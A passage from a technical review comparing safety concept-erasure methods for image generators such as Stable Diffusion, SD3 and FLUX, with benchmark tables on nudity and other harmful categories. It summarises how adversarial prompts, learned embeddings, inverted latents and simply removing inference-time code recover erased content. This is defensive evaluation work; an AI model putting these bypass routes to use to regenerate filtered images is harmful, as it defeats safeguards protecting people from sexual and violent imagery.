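| Shi and colleagues | 83.1% | 33.1% | 13.4% | – | 29.6% | – |
| Yoon and colleagues | 83.1% | 33.1% | 13.4% | 11.4% | – | – |
| Kil and colleagues, NudeNet | 63.3% | 53.2% | 8.9% | 8.9% | – | 11.4% |
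| Kil and colleagues, full nudity | 50.6% | 49.4% | 0.0% | 11.4% | – | 2.5% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 70.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% | – | – | – |

UCE's scores range from 8.4% to 53.2%. Differences between detectors can't be the only cause, because Kil and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both used vision-language models and still disagree about whether UCE helps at all. The prompts also differ. Xiang and colleagues' percentages fit a set of 95 prompts, so three different selections seem to be called Ring-A-Bell. The teams may also have used different versions of the UCE edit. RECE scores low in every row, but nearly half of its images in the test behind the full nudity row had no person in them.

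The UnlearnDiff results conflict in a similar way. Yoon and colleagues report that attacks on RECE succeeded 65.5% of the time, while NudeNet flagged only 9.2% of RECE's images in Kil and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Yoon and colleagues used prompts tailored to the edited model, while Kil and colleagues used a fixed list. A fixed list would make every method look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts to that method.

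### Seven kinds of harm, one at a time and together

A method that handles nudity well may fail on I2P's other categories. Kil and colleagues removed one category's concept at a time, then all seven at once, and the table gives the safety rates.

| Category | Unmodified | SAFREE, one concept | EBSG, one concept | SAFREE, all seven | EBSG, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 68.3% | 83.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
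| Violence | 36.7% | 73.3% | 88.3% | 48.3% | 85.0% |
| Self-harm | 43.3% | 36.7% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Shocking images | 15.0% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Illegal activity | 31.7% | 35.0% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Harassment | 25.0% | 28.3% | 63.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Hate | 25.0% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Average | 35.0% | 54.5% | 73.6% | 41.9% | 73.1% |

Sexual content was the easiest category for both methods. Illegal activity and self-harm were much harder for EBSG, even when it targeted only one of them. When it targeted only illegal activity, 38.3% of its images were irrelevant and 15.0% still showed a clear violation.

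A yes-or-no count of violations would be especially misleading for illegal activity. RECE left a clear violation in only 1.7% of images, far fewer than EBSG, but 85.0% of its images were unrelated to the subject. Its safety rate was 13.3%, lower than the unmodified model's.

EBSG's average barely changes when it removes all seven concepts, but the types of failure shift. Clear violations fell from 12.1% to 7.9% of images, while irrelevant images rose from 14.3% to 19.1%. The shift is clearest for self-harm, where clear violations fell from 28.3% to 5.0% and irrelevant images rose from 13.3% to 28.3%. Kil and colleagues suggest that the examples for one concept can catch harm that those for a related concept miss, such as self-harm in a violent scene.

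SAFREE's drop in safety rate from 54.5% to 41.9% has been attributed largely to semantic collapse, in which it generates irrelevant images. This explains the drop for hate, but not the largest drop, which was for shocking images. In that category, clear violations rose from 16.7% to 68.3%, while irrelevant images rose only from 1.7% to 6.7%. SAFREE mostly stopped removing the harmful content there and, to a lesser extent, for violence. Irrelevant images also became common for self-harm, but they replaced clear violations almost one for one, so the safety rate stayed at 36.7%.

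Among the other methods, TRCE came closest to EBSG, with averages of 64.8% for one concept and 66.9% for all seven, but it requires gradient training. UCE and Double Projections averaged only 33.8% and 38.3% for one concept, about the same as the unmodified model. Double Projections did much better on sexual content when it removed all seven concepts, with a safety rate of 95.0% compared with EBSG's 88.3%.

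Some of these comparisons may be unfair to the older methods. In Kil and colleagues' I2P test, with sexual content as the only target, RECE left full nudity in 28.3% of the images, the same share as the unmodified model. But Gong and colleagues had found that RECE removed about 90% of exposed body parts on I2P, and Kil and colleagues found no full nudity in RECE's Ring-A-Bell images in their adversarial test. They may have given RECE a different target text for the I2P test.

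The ranking here also depends on the judge. Kil and colleagues rescored the six non-sexual categories with Q16, which flagged fewer images from EBSG than from SAFREE in the shocking, harassment and hate categories. But for self-harm, Q16 flagged 55.0% of EBSG's images and 21.7% of SAFREE's, while the vision-language model rated 28.3% of EBSG's and 61.7% of SAFREE's as clear violations. The volunteers' votes somewhat support the vision-language model, whose agreement with them on self-harm was 82.1% when the safe and partial ratings were merged. Kil and colleagues didn't check Q16 against people in the same way.

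Removing more concepts doesn't always make the task harder. EBSG's safety rate for violence was 88.3% when it removed only violence, 63.3% when it also removed sexual content, 76.7% with shocking images added, and 85.0% with all seven concepts. Competition between the concepts could explain the initial fall, because EBSG assigns each image position to only one family of examples at a time. Kil and colleagues tracked these assignments for one prompt that combined nudity with a knife attack. In the region where the two concepts overlapped, the sexual families got 96.6% of positions at the first step. The violence families had 72.1% by step 20, but the composition has largely formed by then. When EBSG removes more concepts, the examples for shocking images and self-harm may cover some of the blood and injuries that the violence families miss.

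## Removal beyond the prompt: other inputs, newer generators and access to the weights

All the tests so far have used words, sometimes nonsensical ones, to request the target. An image generator can also start from a precomputed embedding or an existing picture. These inputs help show whether a removal method has deleted a concept or only broken the link between the concept and its name.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes two ways a method might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the word "church" no longer leads the model to draw a church, but another input still could. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw a church whatever the input, and draws something similar instead. The second should be harder to get around, but should also do more damage to related concepts.

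### Searching for what remains

The researchers tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three artistic styles. Only UCE and RECE are training-free. The other five (ESD-x, ESD-u, gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO) use gradient training. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting pictures of the target concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for inputs that bring the target back and trains the model against them.

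The first five rows give the share of images in which a classifier recognised the target, and the last row gives accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Test | UCE | RECE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent | Task Vector | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8% | 7.2% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
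| Learned embedding | 71.2% | 58.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Picture begun by the original model | 62.1% | 45.4% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 21.2% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 13.0% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 2.7% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0% | 71.7% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.2% | 60.4% | 52.8% |

A learned embedding is a vector fitted to example pictures of the target. RECE did well against adversarial prompts but not against these vectors. This is to be expected, because its edit usually leaves some embedding that can restore the old keys and values.

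In the fourth test, the unmodified model runs the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. The target's outline may already be there by then, so a high score could be mostly due to the unmodified model. But gradient ascent scored only 3.2% from the same kind of start, which suggests that the other edited models also help produce the target.

The extra-noise test adds more randomness than usual at each step and keeps the best of several attempts, so its figures overstate what one attempt would produce. The researchers also tried ordinary random samplers, which produced the target in 17% to 18% of images from the UCE-edited model, compared with close to 0% for a sampler that adds no noise. If those figures count single attempts, a routine change of sampler undoes part of the edit.

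A further test, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture, is less useful because the classifier received the whole picture, including the visible part of the target. It recognised the target in 62% to 69% of cases for every method.

These results suggest that UCE and RECE mostly avoid the target, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying it. STEREO is harder to classify because it resisted learned embeddings but often completed a picture that the original model had begun. Gradient ascent and STEREO also had the lowest accuracy on unrelated concepts.

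### M-ErasureBench: text, embeddings and latents

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only UCE is training-free. Receler includes adversarial prompts in its training. The targets were the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 150 images per class, and an object detector measured how often the target appeared.

The benchmark covers three kinds of input:

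- **Text prompts** name the class directly or come from the Ring-A-Bell attack.
- **Learned embeddings** capture the object in a reference picture. Someone can fit them on the edited model, which requires its weights, or fit them on the original model and transfer them.
- **Inverted latents** come from running the denoising steps backwards on a picture, which gives a noisy latent from which the model can rebuild it. This too is possible with either model.

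| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding from the edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding from the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from a slightly altered picture | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Latent from the edited model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
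| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The unmodified model drew the target for 96.1% of ordinary prompts. Some of the detections that remain after removal may be false alarms, since Xiong and colleagues used a different detector and found the target in less than 3% of UCE's and Receler's images for simple prompts. The rises to 90% and above are too large for false alarms to explain.

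Access to the edited weights makes a big difference for learned embeddings. Without it, UCE's rate fell from 90.4% to 35.7%, although slightly altering the reference picture raised it to 54.2%. Receler stayed near its ordinary rate unless the embedding came from the edited model. Weng and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods "largely fail" with learned embeddings is therefore too broad, given Receler's results.

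All three methods failed against inverted latents. For UCE it made no difference which model produced the latent, probably because the edited model behaves almost like the original when the prompt is empty. The two predictions in the guidance formula are then the same, and the only text that reaches cross-attention is the empty prompt, whose keys and values UCE hardly changes. When the prompt named the target, the rate for latents from the original model fell to 34.7%, presumably because the edited name steered the image away from the target.

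Latents also transferred from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the edited 1.4 models, with rates of 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. Weng and colleagues describe these rates as higher than those for latents from the original 1.4 model, but the UCE rate was lower.

An inverted latent already contains most of the picture, so rebuilding the picture from it is weaker evidence that the model retains the target than generating the target from random noise. Anyone using an inverted latent must also already have a picture of the target. The practical concern is image editing, where people start from an existing photograph and a safeguard that responds only to the target's name may never activate.

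### IRECE: replacing part of the latent with noise

Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE, which acts once, after about 10 of the 50 steps. It adds up the cross-attention maps for the target's name over all layers and marks the positions above a threshold in a mask $M$. It then replaces the latent $x_t$ with fresh noise $\xi$ at those positions:

$$x_t^* = (1-M)\odot x_t + M\odot\xi$$

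The edited model continues from that point, where the latent is still mostly noise, so the new patch can blend in. Starting late leaves too few steps for the correction, while starting early disrupts the whole composition. The same is true of Concept Corrector's first check, which comes at about the same stage.

For latents from the edited model with an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. The effect varied a lot by class. With UCE, the rate for trucks fell from 95.3% to 26.7%, but the rate for automobiles fell only from 98.0% to 82.0%. The evidence that the rest of the picture survives is limited to examples, with no measurements.

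The description of IRECE is inconsistent about which model the attention maps come from. In the main text, they come from the unmodified model, but in the supplement's algorithm, they come from the edited model when the attacker has its weights. A service could keep both models, but someone who received both would have no need to get around the edit.

### What this implies for methods that leave the weights alone

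M-ErasureBench includes none of the methods that act only during generation. Judging by their formulas, SAFREE, Semantic Surgery and AdaVD would find almost nothing to edit when given an inverted latent and an empty prompt, because they look for the target in the prompt. EBSG's gate would presumably stay closed, because an empty prompt has no direction to compare with the target's, even though the image probe could have located the target.

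SLD would still apply a correction, because it compares the current prediction with one for the unwanted text. GLoCE's gate depends on image features, Concept Corrector checks the image itself, and ActErase inserts its stored values into every image. These methods have a better chance in principle, but this is a deduction from how they work, not a test result.

### A test with no text at all

Xiang and colleagues evaluated VisualErase, their gradient-trained method, with TINA+, a stronger text-free test. TINA+ also works backwards from pictures to test whether a model can still generate the target without a prompt. The table compares TINA+'s success rate with the share of ordinary target prompts that still produced the target.

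| Method | Training-free | Van Gogh, prompts | Van Gogh, TINA+ | Nudity, prompts | Nudity, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 76.0% | 76.0% | 35.6% | 42.4% |
| UCE | yes | – | – | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| RECE | yes | 18.0% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | no | 0.0% | 68.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | no | 0.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

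Nudity was about as easy to elicit from the edited models as from the unmodified one, except for VisualErase. Training against adversarial inputs didn't protect AdvUnlearn or STEREO here. With Taylor Swift as the target, STEREO blocked six other attacks completely, but TINA+ succeeded in 94% of cases.

VisualErase trains the model on pairs of pictures, one with the target concept and one without, such as a painting and a realistic version of the same scene. The model learns to denoise the first towards the second, both with the original prompt and with an empty one. When Xiang and colleagues trained with only the original prompt, the TINA+ attack recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases, so the model had kept most of its ability to draw the style.

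They also varied which weights the training could change. TINA+ still succeeded in 46% of cases when they trained only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, but never when they trained only the self-attention layers, in which image positions draw information from one another. CURE, Double Projections and Orthogonal Concept Erasure also change only key or value matrices. If gradient training aimed at text-free generation can't remove a style through those matrices, a formula that considers only text embeddings is unlikely to do so.

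That argument rests on one style and 50 test images. VisualErase also trains the model's behaviour with an empty prompt, which is close to what TINA+ measures, so VisualErase's perfect score doesn't prove the concept is gone.

### What adversarial training achieves and costs

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different methods remove nudity under three attacks: UnlearnDiff, Ring-A-Bell and one that uses a learned embedding. Of these methods, only AdvUnlearn and STEREO are adversarially trained. BARRIER, the method the paper introduces, uses gradient training without adversarial examples, and UCE and RECE are training-free.

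| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | Learned embedding | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 74.7% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 14.13 | 31.33 |
| UCE | 20.0% | 70.5% | 35.8% | 70.5% | – | – |
| RECE | 4.2% | 53.1% | 9.5% | 46.3% | 14.90 | 30.94 |
| BARRIER | 3.2% | 37.9% | 16.8% | 13.7% | 16.61 | 30.39 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 15.84 | 29.27 |
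| STEREO | 1.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 15.70 | 30.23 |

The table leaves out UCE's image-quality scores because the published ones repeat ESD's exactly and contradict those given for UCE elsewhere in *BARRIER*.

Adversarial training stopped almost all prompt attacks, which no training-free method in these comparisons did. Its protection depends on what the training covered. AdvUnlearn blocked adversarial prompts but not learned embeddings, whereas STEREO withstood both.

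The damage looks modest by FID and CLIP score, and BARRIER, which uses no adversarial training, has an even worse FID. But these scores are based on ordinary captions and can miss damage to particular concepts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.8% of STEREO's images, compared with 71.7% for RECE. STEREO also takes longer to prepare. Xiang and colleagues needed 30 minutes on an H100 graphics processor to remove one style with it, while RECE takes a few seconds.

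### SAFREE and EBSG on newer image generators

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. Yoon and colleagues also tested SAFREE on SDXL, a larger model that still uses a U-Net, and on Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), which uses a transformer. The table gives attack success rates for nudity.

| Prompts | SDXL | SDXL with SAFREE | SD3 | SD3 with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
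| P4D | 70.9% | 28.5% | 71.5% | 27.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 53.2% | 24.1% | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 50.1% | 16.9% | 52.8% | 16.5% |
| UnlearnDiff | 34.5% | 24.6% | 59.8% | 30.2% |

SAFREE roughly halved successful attacks on both models and hardly changed the CLIP score on ordinary captions. Its weakest result on SD3 was against Ring-A-Bell, where it prevented only a third of the successful attacks, compared with more than four fifths on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SD3 encodes the prompt with T5 as well as CLIP, so the unwanted concept may reach the image in a form that SAFREE's subspace captures less well. Yoon and colleagues don't test this explanation.

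Kil and colleagues ran several methods on SD3 with the I2P categories and with MJA, a set of prompts that describe harmful scenes through metaphors. These are average safety rates, so higher is better:

| Method | I2P | MJA |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified SD3 | 41.2% | 26.0% |
| SAFREE | 47.9% | 32.8% |
| UCE | 48.6% | 30.5% |
| RECE | 51.0% | 37.8% |
| EBSG | 65.0% | 51.0% |

EBSG kept a clear lead on SD3, but its improvement on I2P was 24 points, down from 39 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SAFREE, which was well ahead of RECE on the older model, was slightly behind it on SD3. Rankings from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore unreliable for newer generators. Kil and colleagues also applied EBSG to FLUX.1-dev, another transformer.

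### What replaces the cross-attention map

SD3 has no separate cross-attention layers. It places the image positions and the text tokens in one sequence and lets each element attend to all the others. With $I$ for image and $T$ for text, the attention weights form four blocks:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\begin{bmatrix}Q_I\\Q_T\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}K_I\\K_T\end{bmatrix}^{\top}\right)=\begin{bmatrix}A_{II}&A_{IT}\\A_{TI}&A_{TT}\end{bmatrix}$$

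The block $A_{IT}$ records how strongly each image position attends to each text token. EBSG takes its masks from this kind of sub-matrix and is otherwise unchanged.

The weights in $A_{IT}$ are on a different scale from those in a U-Net. In cross-attention, a position's weights over the text tokens add up to one, whereas in joint attention that total also includes its weights over image positions. If a position gives 0.80 of its attention to image positions and 0.05 to the word "knife", that word has a quarter of the 0.20 left for text, so cross-attention with the same scores would give it 0.25. EBSG rescales each map before applying its threshold, which removes much of this difference. A method that applies a fixed threshold to raw attention would need a new threshold.

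Joint attention causes a deeper problem for methods that rewrite weights by formula. UCE relies on each layer receiving the same fixed embedding of a word. In a joint transformer, the text tokens also attend to the image, so after the first block the representation of "nudity" depends on the partly generated image. An edit calculated from the original embedding may therefore fit later layers poorly.

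Results on FLUX are consistent with this concern. Miksa and colleagues report that UCE reduced NudeNet detections on I2P from 605 to 173 but also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 30.87 to 24.56. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE achieved a similar reduction with a loss of only 0.5 points. EraseAnything, a gradient-trained method designed for this kind of transformer, left 199 detections on FLUX and kept the score at 30.24. Double Projections avoids the problem by editing FLUX's embedding layers, before text and image mix.

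Meng and colleagues also tested Concept Corrector on PixArt, a transformer that keeps separate cross-attention layers. The method's detector should transfer easily to other generators because it works on a decoded picture, but the correction step needs cross-attention or an equivalent.

NLCE would need the most changes to work on another generator. Shi and colleagues report experiments only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and all three of the method's stages depend on that model's cross-attention weights or attention maps. The threshold for live tokens also depends on the length of CLIP's embeddings, so it would have to be reset for another text encoder.

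### Video

Yoon and colleagues applied SAFREE to two video generators, the U-Net-based ZeroScopeT2V and the transformer-based CogVideoX-5B. They generated clips from 296 prompts in the SafeSora collection and had GPT-4o judge 16 frames from each clip. The table gives the share of clips that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

| Category | ZeroScopeT2V | With SAFREE | CogVideoX-5B | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
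| Violence | 71.7% | 50.6% | 80.1% | 59.0% |
| Terrorism | 76.0% | 52.0% | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| Racism | 73.3% | 57.8% | 73.3% | 64.4% |
| Sexual content | 51.5% | 18.2% | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| Animal abuse | 66.7% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 48.1% |

SAFREE helped in every category, but at least half of the clips for violence, terrorism and racism remained unsafe. As with still images, sexual content was the easiest to suppress. Some categories are small. The percentages for racism are consistent with a set of 45 prompts, so the improvement on CogVideoX-5B amounts to four clips. The test does not measure video quality or whether the clips still follow their prompts.

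### Who can leave the protection out

SLD, SAFREE, EBSG, Semantic Surgery, AdaVD and Concept Corrector exist only in the code that generates the image, so anyone who has the weights can leave them out. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* gives this as the reason later research turned to changing the weights. NLCE's edited matrices from Stage 1 could be saved with the model, but Stages 2 and 3 have to run each time the model generates an image.

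When a service keeps the weights on its own computers, users send a prompt and receive a picture, so they can't skip a step in the generation code. An inference-time method is then as hard for them to disable as a weight edit, and is easier to update when a new target comes up. If the service accepts only text, users also can't supply a learned embedding or a latent. The results on embeddings and latents become relevant once it offers personalisation or editing of uploaded pictures.

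For a model that people can download, a weight edit is at least harder to undo than a safeguard that can be removed by deleting a line of code. But anyone who downloads the model has the access needed to learn embeddings like those that brought back concepts that UCE had targeted in 90.4% of images. Weng and colleagues also cite work by George and colleagues, who revived erased concepts by fine-tuning a model on a few examples. Releasing an edited model doesn't affect copies of the original that are already in circulation, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has been public for years.

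IRECE has the same limitation because it runs during generation. In the tests where the attacker has the edited model's weights, it protects only if someone else controls the sampler.
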